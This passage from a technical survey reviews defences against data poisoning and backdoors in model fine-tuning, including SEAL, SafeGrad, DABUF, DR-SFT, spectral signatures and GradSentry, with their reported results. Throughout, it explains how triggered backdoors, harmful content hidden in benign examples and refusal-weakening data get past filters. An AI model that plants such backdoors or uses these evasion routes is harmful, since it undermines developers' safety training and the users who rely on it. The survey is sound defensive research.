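| SEAL 20%, Phi-3 | 20 h | 3 h | 14.2 | 3.3 |

With 20% of the data, random selection was as safe as SEAL and needed no ranking. A random fifth of RedOrca contains the same proportion of unsafe conversations as the whole, so the gain in safety must come from training less on them. SEAL is safer than random selection when the defender wants to keep most of the examples.

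The rankings worked across model families, whereas ScaleBiO's weights for data sources differed a lot between families. The choice of model may matter less for which examples are harmful than for which sources are most useful. A company can also reuse a ranking whenever it fine-tunes on the same data, but that saves little if every customer brings a new dataset.

SEAL made little difference when the data contained nothing harmful. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 49,900 benign examples, using another instruction dataset as the safe set and keeping 90% of the examples. SEAL's win rates were 52.0 on HH, 49.8 on SlimOrca and 52.6 on HEx-PHI.

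None of these tests used a trigger. Triggered examples would barely raise the loss on untriggered safe answers. SEAL might still catch them if a model trained on the safe set assigns their answers low probability, but the RedOrca results don't show whether it would.

### Why not mix the trusted examples into training?

A defender with a safe set could add it to the fine-tuning data, as SafeInstr does. This needs no ranking, and the model learns directly from the trusted answers, but the harmful examples stay in the data.

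Suppose a model can't distinguish the harmful prompts in the customer's data from the risky prompts in the safe set, and learns a single probability of complying. With 50 harmful answers and 100 refusals, the training loss is lowest at a probability of $50/150$, or one third. With 250 harmful answers and the same 100 refusals, the loss is lowest at $250/350$, or about 71%. Removing the harmful answers would bring the probability to zero in both cases.

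Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, measured something similar on Gemma-3-4B. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples of classifying film reviews by sentiment, with some replaced by harmful answers. The defences could use 100 safety examples. The harmful score is the share of answers to harmful test prompts that a safety classifier flagged. At 5% harmful data, mixing in the safety examples reduced the score from 34.9% to 3.1%, and no other method in the comparison did better. At 25%, it reduced the score only from 53.8% to 37.5%.

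Xiao and Chen (2025), in *A Unified Understanding of Offline Data Selection and Online Self-refining Generation*, compare selection with mixing in theory. They assume that some parameter setting fits every fine-tuning example perfectly and another fits the whole trusted set perfectly, but no setting does both. A fine-tuning example is *useful* if some parameter setting fits it perfectly, fits no other fine-tuning example perfectly, and gives the lowest possible loss on the trusted set. Otherwise it is *useless*.

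Their first main result is that every optimal solution of the bilevel problem gives useless examples zero weight, provided at least one example is useful. The second is that the resulting model has a strictly lower loss on the trusted data than a model trained on all the fine-tuning data, or on any mixture of the fine-tuning and trusted data. A further theorem extends the second result to new test data, provided the test data resemble the trusted data, both sets are large enough and the loss on any single example is bounded.

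A model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, shows how this works. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac12(a-1)^2$ on the first fine-tuning example and $\tfrac12(b-1)^2$ on the second, and the trusted loss is $\tfrac12 b^2$. The first example is useful because $a=1$, $b=0$ fits both it and the trusted set, but the second is useless because fitting it requires $b=1$, while the trusted loss is smallest at $b=0$.

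| Training | $b$ | Trusted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both fine-tuning examples | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mixture, half the weight on trusted data | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Mixture, 90% of the weight on trusted data | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Bilevel selection | 0 | 0 |

The theorem guarantees that selection does better, but not by how much. A defender can make the gap as small as they like by putting enough weight on the trusted data.

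The example also shows a gap between the theorem and SEAL. Once the second example is removed, the remaining fine-tuning data don't determine $b$. The solution to the bilevel problem then has $b = 0$, because any inner solution is allowed and this one fits the trusted set best. SEAL instead fine-tunes the original model again on only the selected examples, so $b$ would keep its starting value. That value is probably close to 0 for a model that already gives safe answers, but the theorem doesn't cover this retraining.

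The definition of a useful example does not exclude backdoor examples. A model can give a harmful answer after a trigger and still refuse every trusted prompt, so a triggered example counts as useful, and even a perfect solution of the bilevel problem need not remove it.

Xiao and Chen tested selection on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with RedOrca and safe SlimOrca data. The loss on held-out safe data was 0.94 after training on RedOrca alone, 0.88 with an equal mixture and 0.85 with selection. This order agrees with the theory, but the difference of 0.03 between mixing and selection is a loss on general instructions, so it is weak evidence of how often a model would answer a harmful request. Selection took little extra computing time in a parallel experiment on data quality, at 11.75 hours on one H100 processor compared with 10.53 for mixing.

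They also tried replacing answers instead of dropping examples. During training, the model wrote new answers to the 10% of questions with the lowest weights and trained on them in place of the originals. The loss on safe data fell further, to 0.82. Replacing answers is the nearest equivalent to correcting a label, because it keeps the question and discards only the faulty answer. It depends on the model still being safe enough to write good replacements.

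### Starting from known unsafe examples

A provider may have examples of unsafe answers. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses these as the target instead of safe answers. Its method, DABUF, scores each training example by the cosine between its gradient and the average gradient of the known unsafe examples. Up to a constant, this is the normalised dot product that worked well for tracing bad outputs. An example with a high score makes unsafe answers more likely.

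Pan, Shi and colleagues found that a harmful answer from the fine-tuned model, the obvious choice of target, works poorly when the answer is long, because most of its words are harmless and their gradients outweigh those of the few that matter. They therefore ran a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, over the training set and had people check the examples it flagged, always fewer than 200. They used the confirmed unsafe examples as the target. The method then removed the 100 highest-scoring training examples, and the team retrained the model.

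They hid unsafe examples among 41,573 ordinary conversations from a dataset called UltraChat. One version contained 97 from ToxicChat, a collection of real user conversations, and another contained 65 from XSTest, a set of test questions about safety. Both versions also included more than 120 safe answers to unsafe prompts. (The paper puts the unsafe share below 0.025%, but its own counts give about 0.2%.)

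On ToxicChat, 51 of DABUF's top 100 examples were unsafe when it used Llama-3-8B, compared with 46 for WildGuard, the best of the classifiers. People had presumably already confirmed some of the 51. On XSTest, WildGuard did slightly better. The table shows the percentage of unsafe test prompts that received an unsafe answer after retraining.

| Training data | Llama-3-8B, ToxicChat | Llama-3-8B, XSTest | Gemma-2-9B, ToxicChat | Gemma-2-9B, XSTest |
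|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 93.3 | 50 | 90.0 | 100 |
| Filtered by Llama Guard 3 | 90.0 | 50 | 90.0 | 30 |
| Filtered by WildGuard | 90.0 | 15 | 80.0 | 20 |
| Filtered by DABUF | 86.7 | 5 | 66.7 | 15 |
| UltraChat only | 66.7 | 0 | 83.3 | 70 |

DABUF has the lowest rate of the three filters in every column, even on XSTest, where it found fewer unsafe examples than WildGuard. This fits the idea that a gradient score picks out the examples that most affect the model. But the test sets had only 30 and 20 prompts, so the difference between 86.7% and 90.0% is one prompt. Gemma trained on the DABUF-filtered data was also safer than a Gemma model not trained on the unsafe data, probably because the filtered model had trained on the added safe answers.

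Gradients aren't diluted when outputs are short. In a second experiment, the training set held 10,000 biographies with an occupation to predict, plus 150 biased ones that tied the occupation to gender. DABUF used the model's own biased predictions as the target and found 61 biased examples in its top 100 with Llama-3-8B and 67 with Gemma-2-9B. Retraining reduced the gender gap from 0.08 to 0.02 for Gemma, but only from 0.16 to 0.14 for Llama.

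A score based on harmful examples alone can also rank ordinary data badly. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) looked for harmless-looking examples that weaken refusals by scoring the Alpaca instruction dataset against ten harmful examples. Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 47% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on the 100 highest-scoring examples and 53% after fine-tuning on the 100 lowest-scoring ones, so the ranking did not identify the examples that weaken refusals most.

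He and colleagues fixed this by subtracting each example's similarity to safe answers to the same ten prompts:

$$s_i = g_i^\top g_{\text{harm}} - g_i^\top g_{\text{safe}}$$

With this score, the top 100 examples gave 67% and the bottom 100 gave 4%, compared with 13% for random examples. A feature the prompts share, such as topic or format, contributes to both terms and largely cancels, leaving the difference between complying and refusing.

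Many of the examples that weakened refusals were lists or mathematics problems. A customer building a mathematics tutor would need such problems, so a provider that filtered examples only by their effect on safety could ruin a legitimate dataset.

### Editing the updates instead of the data

Yi and colleagues keep all the customer's examples and change what the model learns from them. At every training step, their method, SafeGrad, computes the gradient $g_u$ of a batch of the customer's data and the gradient $g_s$ of a batch of safety examples. If the dot product of the two is negative, a step on the customer's batch would raise the safety loss. The method then removes the part of $g_u$ that causes the conflict:

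$$g_u' = g_u - \frac{g_u^\top g_s}{\|g_s\|^2}\, g_s$$

This is known as *gradient surgery*. Suppose $g_s = (1, 0)$ and $g_u = (-0.5, 1)$. Their dot product is −0.5, and surgery turns $g_u$ into $(0, 1)$. The model still learns everything in the second direction, and to first order this part of the step leaves the safety loss unchanged. The method then adds $g_s$, so the step follows $(1, 1)$ instead of the $(0.5, 1)$ it would follow without surgery.

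The dot product is the one-step score from Learning to Reweight, computed over a whole batch. Surgery keeps what the conflicting examples teach about the customer's task, which a method that edits the data would lose by reducing their weight. But surgery leaves no cleaned dataset to inspect or reuse, and the provider has to repeat the calculation in every training run. It also accounts only for the effect of the next step, so small effects that build up over many steps could still get through.

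Yi and colleagues also changed the safety loss. They penalise any difference between the fine-tuned and original models' next-token predictions on the safety prompts, instead of training on fixed refusals. This gives a target for every possible token and makes much better use of a small set of examples. With ten safety examples, the harmful score was 4.6% using this loss and 31.5% using the ordinary one.

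With 100 safety examples, SafeGrad kept the harmful score between 3.3% and 4.4% as the harmful share rose from 5% to 25%. Average accuracy on the customer's task was 93.7%, compared with 94.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. At a harmful share of 20%, mixing gave a harmful score of 32.7%, surgery with the ordinary loss 11.7%, and surgery with the new loss 4.4%. The drop from 32.7% to 11.7% may not be due to surgery alone, because SafeGrad also gives the safety gradient as much weight as the customer's at every step, while in a simple mixture only about one example in 11 is a safety example.

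The full method used 3.8 times as much processor memory and time as ordinary fine-tuning, and the version with the ordinary loss used about twice as much. The harmful training data, the safety examples and the test prompts all came from versions of one dataset, BeaverTails, so the results may be worse for kinds of harm that the safety set doesn't cover.

The attacks carried no trigger. The cosine between the two gradients was 0.02 for clean data and only −0.16 when all the customer's data were harmful, so the gradients conflict only weakly even when no trigger hides the harm. A triggered example may barely conflict with untriggered refusals, in which case surgery would leave its gradient as it is.

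### Harm inside an otherwise useful example

Both SEAL and DABUF accept or reject whole examples, which is too coarse when an example is mostly good but contains a little harmful material. Suppose an answer has 270 useful tokens with a loss of 1 each and 30 harmful tokens with a loss of 4 each. SEAL would use the average loss of 1.3, which is much closer to the loss of an ordinary answer (1) than to that of an entirely harmful one (4). If the defender keeps the example, the model trains on the harmful tokens, but dropping it also discards the 270 useful ones.

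*Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that two safety classifiers blocked far fewer examples when the harmful content was inside otherwise useful ones. Its remedy, DR-SFT, works on individual tokens. It compares two fixed reference models: the original safety-trained model and a copy that the defender has fine-tuned on harmful data. The two models give similar probabilities on harmless text, but the copy gives much higher ones at the start of a harmful answer.

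Let $r$ be the safe model's probability for a token divided by the unsafe model's. At the settings that An and colleagues used, the token's gradient has a weight of roughly

$$w = \min\Bigl(1,\; \frac{2r}{1+r}\Bigr)$$

If the two models give the token the same probability, $r = 1$ and the token has its usual effect on training. If the safe model gives it a hundredth of the probability that the other model does, the weight is 0.02 and the token has almost no effect. SEAL's full version also compares the losses of two models, one of which was trained on safe data, but it compares them on whole examples and updates the models as it runs. DR-SFT has no outer problem, and its weights don't depend on a validation gradient.

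An and colleagues combined harmful content with two useful tasks, solving mathematics problems and summarising conversations. In the triggered test, the trigger was an ordinary mathematics problem, and the training data included refusals of the same kind of harmful request without such a problem. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for ordinary fine-tuning and DR-SFT.

| Useful part | Llama-2-7B, ordinary | Llama-2-7B, DR-SFT | Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | Qwen2.5-7B, DR-SFT | Gemma-3-4B, ordinary | Gemma-3-4B, DR-SFT |
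|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 42.2 | 1.3 | 81.2 | 33.3 | 91.5 | 42.0 |
| Summaries | 77.2 | 48.7 | 83.3 | 40.9 | 90.0 | 75.4 |
| Mathematics, triggered | 85.5 | 26.3 | – | – | 91.2 | 19.6 |

DR-SFT lowered the rate in every case, usually losing a few points on the useful task, but it nearly stopped the attack only on Llama-2-7B, with mathematics problems and no trigger. When the same harmful data formed separate examples, DR-SFT reduced the rate to between 1.8% and 3.9% on all three models. Harmful content is evidently harder to remove when it is inside a useful example, even for a method that works token by token.

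The triggered results matter because the method needs no trusted example that contains the trigger. It evaluates the harmful answer itself, which is in the training data whatever the trigger is. But the method relies on a contrast between two reference models, and An and colleagues warn that this contrast may be too weak for kinds of harm that the unsafe model's training data didn't cover. The contrast disappears if the two models are identical. A backdoor that makes a model recommend one company's products would probably go undetected, since training the unsafe model on dangerous answers wouldn't particularly make it favour that company.

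## Cleaning methods that do not use a validation gradient

A defender without trusted examples or a known bad output can still look for traces that poisoned examples leave in the data or the model. For example, the model may represent a picture of a ship with a trigger and the label "airplane" differently from pictures of real airplanes, or learn it unusually fast. Each method below relies on one such trace and fails when the attack doesn't leave it.

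### Why a defender has to assume something

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* argues that nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without making some assumption. In one experiment, the researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. A classifier trained on these pictures was more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else, so the hat worked as a trigger.

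Suppose a defender receives a training set in which many cats wear hats. An attacker may have pasted the hats on, or the photographer may have liked cats in hats. The files could be identical in both cases, so a program that looks only at the files must produce the same result for both and be wrong in one of them. Backdoors can also arise without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 classifiers more likely to predict "deer".

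A method that claims to need no assumptions therefore makes one that its designers haven't stated. Trusted examples can supply the missing information, though they don't remove the problem. For example, a defender who has a trusted picture of a horse in a hat, labelled "horse", can tell that a hat shouldn't be treated as a sign of a cat. The defender can't learn this from a trusted set without any hats.

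*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* proposes its own assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average output on examples with feature $\phi$ when the training set contains $k$ other examples with that feature. The strength of the feature is

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

Adding one more picture of a rare dog breed greatly improves the model's answers on that breed, so the breed is a strong feature. Grass is a weak feature because one more picture containing it changes little. The argument for assuming that the planted feature is the strongest is that a stronger natural feature would make a better trigger, so a defence would have no reason to single out the planted one. This argument is consistent, but it changes the goal. A developer who wants a model that recognises tennis balls can't delete every picture of one, however strong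 the feature is. Measuring strength directly also takes a lot of computation. For a red square on 1% of CIFAR-10, the researchers trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data, although their detection algorithm uses an approximation that requires less computation.

Another option is to make an assumption about the clean data instead of the trigger. A 2021 method by Levine and Feizi splits the training set into many parts, trains a model on each, and chooses the most common prediction. Each poisoned example is in only one part, so it can change only one model's prediction. If 150 models predict "stop sign" and 100 predict "speed limit", an attacker needs at least 25 poisoned examples to change the result, whatever the trigger looks like. But each part must contain enough data for a model to learn the task. Dividing 50,000 pictures among 250 models leaves 200 for each, and many features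 that matter for accuracy appear in only a few pictures. This limits the guarantee to small numbers of poisoned examples.

### Clusters and directions in the model's features

A network with a backdoor says "airplane" for two different reasons: some pictures show airplanes, and others contain the trigger. The network's internal descriptions of these pictures may therefore form two groups. Activation clustering, published in 2019, looks for the groups in four steps:

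1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. Run every training example through the model and record the activations of its last hidden layer.
3. For each label, compress these activations to a few numbers and split the examples into two clusters.
4. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

The last step is necessary because the clustering algorithm splits every class in two, including the clean ones. An unusually small cluster is suspicious. A more informative check is to train a new model without the cluster and see how it classifies the pictures in that cluster. If it classifies most of them as ships, their "airplane" labels are probably false.

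Spectral signatures, a 2018 method, looks for a direction instead of a cluster. Let $f(x_i)$ be the internal description of example $i$, $\mu$ the average description for its label, and $v$ the direction in which the descriptions with that label vary most. The example's score is

$$s_i = \bigl(v^\top (f(x_i) - \mu)\bigr)^2$$

The defender deletes the examples with the highest scores, usually 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisons they expect, and retrains the model. The method assumes that the poison causes more variation than anything natural does.

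Suppose the descriptions of airplanes have two coordinates. The first has a variance of 9, due to the colour of the sky, and the second has a variance of 1. If 5% of the pictures are poisoned and lie a distance $d$ away along the second coordinate, they add $0.05 \times 0.95 \times d^2$ to its variance. With $d = 15$ the second coordinate's total variance is 11.7, so $v$ points toward the poison. With $d = 6$ the total is only 2.7, so $v$ points along the first coordinate and the defender deletes pictures with unusual skies instead of the poisoned ones.

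SPECTRE (2021) addresses this case. It uses robust statistics, which limit the influence of outliers, to estimate the mean and covariance of the clean pictures alone. It then rescales the descriptions so that clean pictures have a variance of 1 in every direction. The sky no longer dominates, and the poison's direction stands out with a variance of 2.7. With a tenth as much poison, though, that variance would be 1.18, which is hard to detect among the hundreds of directions in a real network.

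All three methods fail if poisoned and clean examples don't separate inside the model. An attacker who knows about the defence can cause this, for example by adding pictures that contain the trigger but keep their correct labels. The model then has to combine the trigger with other features, which brings the poisoned pictures closer to the clean ones.

### Disagreement with neighbours

In a feature-collision attack, the altered frog has the internal description of a dog. For each training example, Deep k-NN finds the $k$ others with the closest descriptions and deletes the example if its label isn't the most common one among them. The altered frog's nearest neighbors are dogs, so the method removes it even though its label is correct.

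The choice of $k$ matters because the attacker usually plants several poisons near the same target. If there are 50 poisoned frogs and $k$ is 5, the five nearest neighbours of a poisoned frog may all be poisoned frogs too, in which case the method keeps it. To outvote the other 49, the method needs at least 50 dogs among the neighbours, so $k$ has to be 99 or more. But with $k$ that large, the method may delete an entire clean class of 40 examples if they lie close to a larger class, because each example has at most 39 neighbours with its own label.

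Deep k-NN also depends on which model computes the features. A model that has learned a backdoor may put all the triggered pictures close together, where their neighbors also have the attacker's label. A model trained on other data would place a triggered ship among ordinary ships, where its "airplane" label would stand out. Neither model helps much against Witches' Brew, which alters the poisons so that their gradients resemble the target's and doesn't need them to be near the target in feature space.

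### Unusual learning behaviour

EPIC, published in 2022, was designed to defend against targeted attacks like Witches' Brew by removing examples with isolated gradients. An altered frog image that pushes the model towards the attacker's goal has to have a gradient that points in a different direction from those of ordinary frog images. After a few passes over the data, EPIC computes an approximate gradient for every example and groups similar gradients within each class. It drops any example that forms a group of its own, continues training, and repeats the check at intervals.

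EPIC doesn't have to find every poison. Only some poisons have gradients close enough to the target's to matter, and those are the ones that become isolated. This fits the result from Δ-Influence, where deleting a fifth of the poisons stopped Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10. But poisons that share a trigger may have similar gradients and form a group, so EPIC's assumption that poisons are isolated suits targeted attacks better than backdoors. Rare clean examples can also be isolated.

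*Anti-Backdoor Learning* exploits the speed with which models fit backdoor examples. It widens the gap between their losses and those of clean examples by changing the training loss to

$$\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\ell(z_i;\theta) - \gamma\bigr)\,\ell(z_i;\theta)$$

Training lowers an example's loss as usual while the loss is above $\gamma$, and raises it once it falls below $\gamma$. The losses of most clean examples stay near $\gamma$. The losses of backdoor examples tend to fall well below it, because the model learns the same simple rule from all of them. The method sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest losses, trains normally for a while, and then trains the model to *increase* its loss on the examples it set aside.

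That last stage means the defender doesn't have to find all the poison. If 5,000 of 50,000 pictures are poisoned, the 500 pictures that the method sets aside contain at most a tenth of the poison, but unlearning the link between the trigger and the label on those 500 can still break it for the rest. If only 50 pictures are poisoned, at least 450 of the 500 are clean, and the model unlearns mostly correct answers. The assumption also fails when the model learns the trigger slowly, or when the easiest clean examples are as easy to learn as the poison.

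Confusion Training disrupts a model's learning of everything except the backdoor. The defender gives random labels to a small clean set and trains a model on it together with the suspect data. The random labels contradict what the model learns about ships and airplanes, but not what it learns about the trigger, because the trigger doesn't appear in the clean set. Training examples that the model still fits are therefore suspicious.

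The four-point backdoor, where the model predicts $a + b\,t$, shows how this works. If we add a clean item with $t=0$ and the wrong label 5, and weight it so heavily that $a$ moves to 5, the loss on each clean training point rises to 8. But $b$ settles at 4, so the model still predicts the poison's label, 9, and the poison's loss stays at 0.

A validation gradient has trouble with backdoors because the trusted set lacks the trigger. Confusion Training uses that same absence to detect poisoned examples. It needs some clean data but no validation loss. It will probably fail when the attack has no trigger, or when the trigger also occurs in the clean set, as a hat might. It could also flag useful examples whose features are missing from the clean set.

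Meta-Sift belongs to this group too, since it assumes that a model trained on the clean part of the data has a high loss on the poison.

### Gradient patterns in language-model data

Many of these methods were built for classifiers and look for poison within each class, but language-model data have no classes. Training the model once on the poisoned data and again after cleaning also takes a lot of compute.

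Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, avoid the extra training run. Their method, GraCeFul, computes gradients on the language model before fine-tuning and assumes that poisoned examples pull it in a recognisably different direction:

1. Compute each training example's gradient for the output layer, which turns the model's last internal description into scores for the next token.
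2. Treat this matrix like a picture and apply a discrete cosine transform, which separates broad patterns from fine detail. Keep the broadest 1/64 and compress it to 32 numbers.
3. Split the examples into two clusters according to the angles between these lists of numbers.
4. Delete the smaller cluster.

Wu and colleagues tested GraCeFul with Llama-2-7B on four question-answering datasets and three backdoors, with 10% of the examples poisoned each time. The attack success rate was zero in all 12 cases, and recall ranged from 87% to 100%. In the worst case, on WebQA, the method missed about 43 of 340 poisoned examples, which weren't enough to implant the backdoor. Filtering one dataset took 40 minutes, compared with 252 minutes for ordinary fine-tuning. When the method used gradients from an early layer instead of the output layer, one attack still succeeded 99% of the time.

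GraCeFul always divides the data into two groups and discards the smaller one. If there is no poison, it deletes clean examples, and if more than half the examples are poisoned, it keeps the poisoned group. It also assumes that the data forms two groups, which could be false if there are several unrelated backdoors.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, score each example separately, which removes the need for a clean majority. They use the same output-layer gradient but measure how evenly it spreads over different directions. Let $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_{16}$ be the 16 largest singular values of the gradient matrix, which give its size in its main directions. The score is the normalised entropy

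$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_l \sigma_l}$$

A gradient scores 0 if it lies in a single direction and 1 if it is spread equally over all 16. The defender plots the scores, puts a threshold in the valley between the low and high groups, and deletes everything above it. If there is no clear valley, the threshold is 0.7.

On Llama-2-7B with 10% poison, GradSentry found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of four datasets and four attacks, and removing them reduced the attack success rate to zero. It was less precise on WebQA, where only 54% to 58% of the deleted examples were poisoned. When the data contained no poison, it kept 89% of WebQA and more than 99% of the other three datasets. Recall stayed at 100% for poison shares from 1% to 90%. Scoring takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example.

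Zhao and colleagues explain the high scores by saying that a poisoned example has to do two things at once, preserve normal behaviour and link the trigger to the attacker's output. Their own formula for the gradient suggests a simpler explanation. For an answer of $T$ tokens it is

$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (p_t - e_{y_t})\,h_t^\top$$

where $p_t$ is the vector of predicted probabilities, $e_{y_t}$ marks the correct token and $h_t$ is the internal description. Each token contributes one direction. If the loss covers only the answer, a one-token answer has an entropy of zero, and longer answers can spread over more directions. Every attack in the tests appended the same sentence, which told the user to click a link, to a normal answer to a factual question. GradSentry may therefore be detecting longer answers.

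The paper's adaptive attack added ordinary sentences to the question and varied how much of the correct answer came before the link. Recall was still 100%, but the attack kept the extra sentence. A better test would replace one short answer with another. Until someone runs it, the perfect recall shows only that the method can find poison that adds text.

### Repeated answers

*Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces RFTC, a two-stage method that finds poisoned samples by searching the answers for recurring malicious text. It ignores the questions, where the trigger is.

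The first stage finds suspicious answers. A small reference model answers each training question, and the method measures what share of the two-word sequences in each sentence of the training answer also occur in the reference answer. It flags the example if any sentence has an overlap below 10%. Checking each sentence separately prevents a long correct answer from hiding a short malicious one. On translation data, this stage flagged nearly all the poison along with 11% to 15% of the clean examples.

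The second stage separates the false alarms from the poisoned answers. It represents each suspicious answer by its words, giving more weight to words that are rare in the rest of the data, and groups the answers into at most ten clusters. Poisoned answers share a phrase, such as "Get out of my way!" at the end of a translation, so their clusters are tight. The method returns the loosest cluster to the training set and deletes the others.

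On two translation datasets and one question-answering dataset, with 1% to 5% of the examples poisoned, RFTC found 96% to 99.8% of the poisoned examples and deleted almost no clean ones. Attack success rates on Llama-2-7B fell from 80–99% to zero. When the data contained no poison, RFTC deleted 0.04% to 9.4% of the examples.

In one test with 10,000 translations and 1% poison, recall dropped to 65%. Chen and colleagues used three malicious phrases, so the method may have put one of them in the cluster it kept. An attacker who gives a different malicious answer each time breaks the method's assumption completely. A task with many good answers also breaks it, because the small model's answer then has little in common with the correct one. Tasks range from translation, which is close to the best case, to instructions such as "write a poem", which are close to the worst.

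### Hidden representations

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, look for fine-tuning examples that weaken refusals, including examples that appear harmless. They assume that the model's internal representations of such examples resemble those of unsafe answers. Their method, LARF, still needs 100 harmful questions as reference data, each paired with both a refusal and a harmful answer.

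LARF first looks for the layer that most affects refusals. It strengthens and weakens each candidate layer by 10% or 20% and counts how often the model refuses 110 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as ones about killing time. In Llama-3-8B, layer 13 had the largest effect. The method then records that layer's activations $r_i$ at the end of each training example and computes

$$s_i = \cos(r_i, r_{\text{unsafe}}) - \cos(r_i, r_{\text{safe}})$$

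where $r_{\text{unsafe}}$ and $r_{\text{safe}}$ are the averages for the harmful answers and the refusals. This is the subtraction that He and colleagues used with gradients, but it needs only a forward pass. Scoring the Alpaca dataset took half an hour on one A100 processor.

The ranking identifies examples that affect refusals. Llama-3.1-8B answered 3.5% of the harmful requests in a standard test before fine-tuning. It answered 39% after fine-tuning on the 1,000 highest-scoring Alpaca examples, 18.5% after fine-tuning on random examples, and none after fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones. Of the 1,000 highest-scoring examples, 872 were point-by-point answers, about three times the usual share.

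Deleting the highest-scoring examples helps much less. Li and colleagues removed the 2,000 highest-scoring of 10,000 examples from three specialised datasets and measured the share of answers to harmful requests that received the worst possible rating. For Llama-3-8B on programming data, the share was 22%, compared with 28% after random deletion. On medical and mathematics data, the difference was less than one percentage point. Evidently, many examples with small individual effects can together weaken refusals, and deleting a fifth of the data leaves most of them in place. None of these tests included a trigger.

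### Rewriting the examples

Filters can fail because they leave too much poison behind. *SafeTune* (2026), which defends language models that write hardware designs, tested its data filter alone. Attack success fell only from 94% to 91% on one model and from 96% to 94% on another.

Rewriting the training data doesn't require the defender to find the poison. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) use a language model to rewrite every training example before fine-tuning, on the assumption that the trigger or the harmful content won't survive. For each example, their method, OBBR, retrieves the most similar examples from a benign dataset and puts them in the rewriter's prompt with general safety instructions. The output replaces the original example. The rewriter was an eight-billion-parameter model that had been modified not to refuse requests, presumably so that it would rewrite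 harmful text.

Halloran and Bhatt tested five backdoors on four models with one to eight billion parameters. Average attack success fell from 74.6% to 30.7%, or to 40.2% when the rewriter saw no benign examples. The results ranged from 16.5% on Qwen-2.5-7B to 44.6% on Llama-3.1-8B. In one experiment, the whole procedure, including fine-tuning and testing, took 6.5 minutes instead of 4.7. They also report that OBBR reduced the effect of poison without a trigger by 55% on average, without reducing performance on ordinary language tasks.

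They prove that adding benign examples to the prompt makes a benign output more likely, but they don't prove how much more likely. The attack still works almost a third of the time, so it remains dangerous.

The choice of what to rewrite matters as much as the quality of the rewriting. Chen and colleagues tested an older defence that translates the questions into another language and back. It removed one kind of trigger from 98.7% of the poisoned translation examples, but the attack still succeeded 72% of the time, because the malicious answers remained and the model could learn to connect them with whatever the rewritten questions had in common. A defender therefore has to rewrite the answers too, which risks introducing errors into any fact or line of code in the dataset.

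### Repairing the trained model

A defender can also leave the data alone and try to remove the backdoor from the finished model. I-BAU, from 2021, does this with a small clean set and no knowledge of the trigger. It assumes that the trigger is a small change that works on many inputs, and solves

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell\bigl(f_\theta(x_j+\delta),\, y_j\bigr)$$

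The inner problem is to find the one change $\delta$ that does the most damage when added to all the clean images. The outer problem is then to adjust the model so that it classifies the changed images correctly, and the two steps repeat.

In the four-point backdoor, the model predicts $1 + 8t$. Suppose the defender allows changes to $t$ of up to 1. Starting from a clean item, the inner search finds $t=1$, where the loss is 32. Training on that input with the correct answer, 1, brings $b$ down to 0. The search finds the trigger from clean data, which the validation gradient can't do because it never changes the trusted inputs.

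This is again a bilevel problem, but the inner variable is the trigger instead of the trained parameters. The most damaging $\delta$ changes with the model, and I-BAU accounts for this with the implicit function theorem. The correction would be zero if the inner search always reached an exact maximum, but in practice the search stops early. The assumption about the trigger fails for large objects such as hats and for attacks that generate a different trigger for each image. Text is also a problem, because one cannot add a small $\delta$ to a word.

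*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) repairs instruction-tuned language models by planting a second backdoor. The defender poisons 1% of the training data with its own trigger and toxic answers, for example an insult followed by the correct solution. This is meant to make the model merge the two triggers into one behaviour, which the defender can then break through further training. At that rate, attack success was close to zero for every type of trigger tested, and accuracy on clean inputs stayed comparable. Smaller amounts didn't reliably stop triggers based on sentence structure or an inserted sentence. The defender must control at least one round of training.

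Relying on such a repair would be risky when the data can still be cleaned. Halloran and Bhatt cite a 2024 experiment in which backdoors survived later safety training, and they consider it an open question how to remove a learned backdoor effectively.

Model repair is the only option when the defender has no access to the training data or can't afford to retrain. When the backdoor didn't come from the data, the only alternative to repair is retraining. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor by manipulating the random numbers in the training algorithm. A company that hires an outside trainer could supply clean data, verify that the trainer followed the agreed procedure, and still receive a model with a backdoor. Someone with the trainer's secret key can then make the model misclassify any input by changing it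 slightly. Because the model looks exactly like an honestly trained one, the company couldn't tell whether a repair had worked. If it has the data and the budget, it would do better to retrain the model with its own random numbers.

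## How the cleaning methods compare

Deleting the whole training set would reduce any poisoning attack's success rate to zero. No published defence goes that far, but some delete half the data. A comparison therefore has to show what is lost by using a defence as well as whether it stops the attack.

### What a comparison has to report

Recall and precision measure how accurately a method deletes poisoned examples. Deleting 40% of a dataset at random removes about 40% of the poison, so a recall figure means little without the number of examples deleted.

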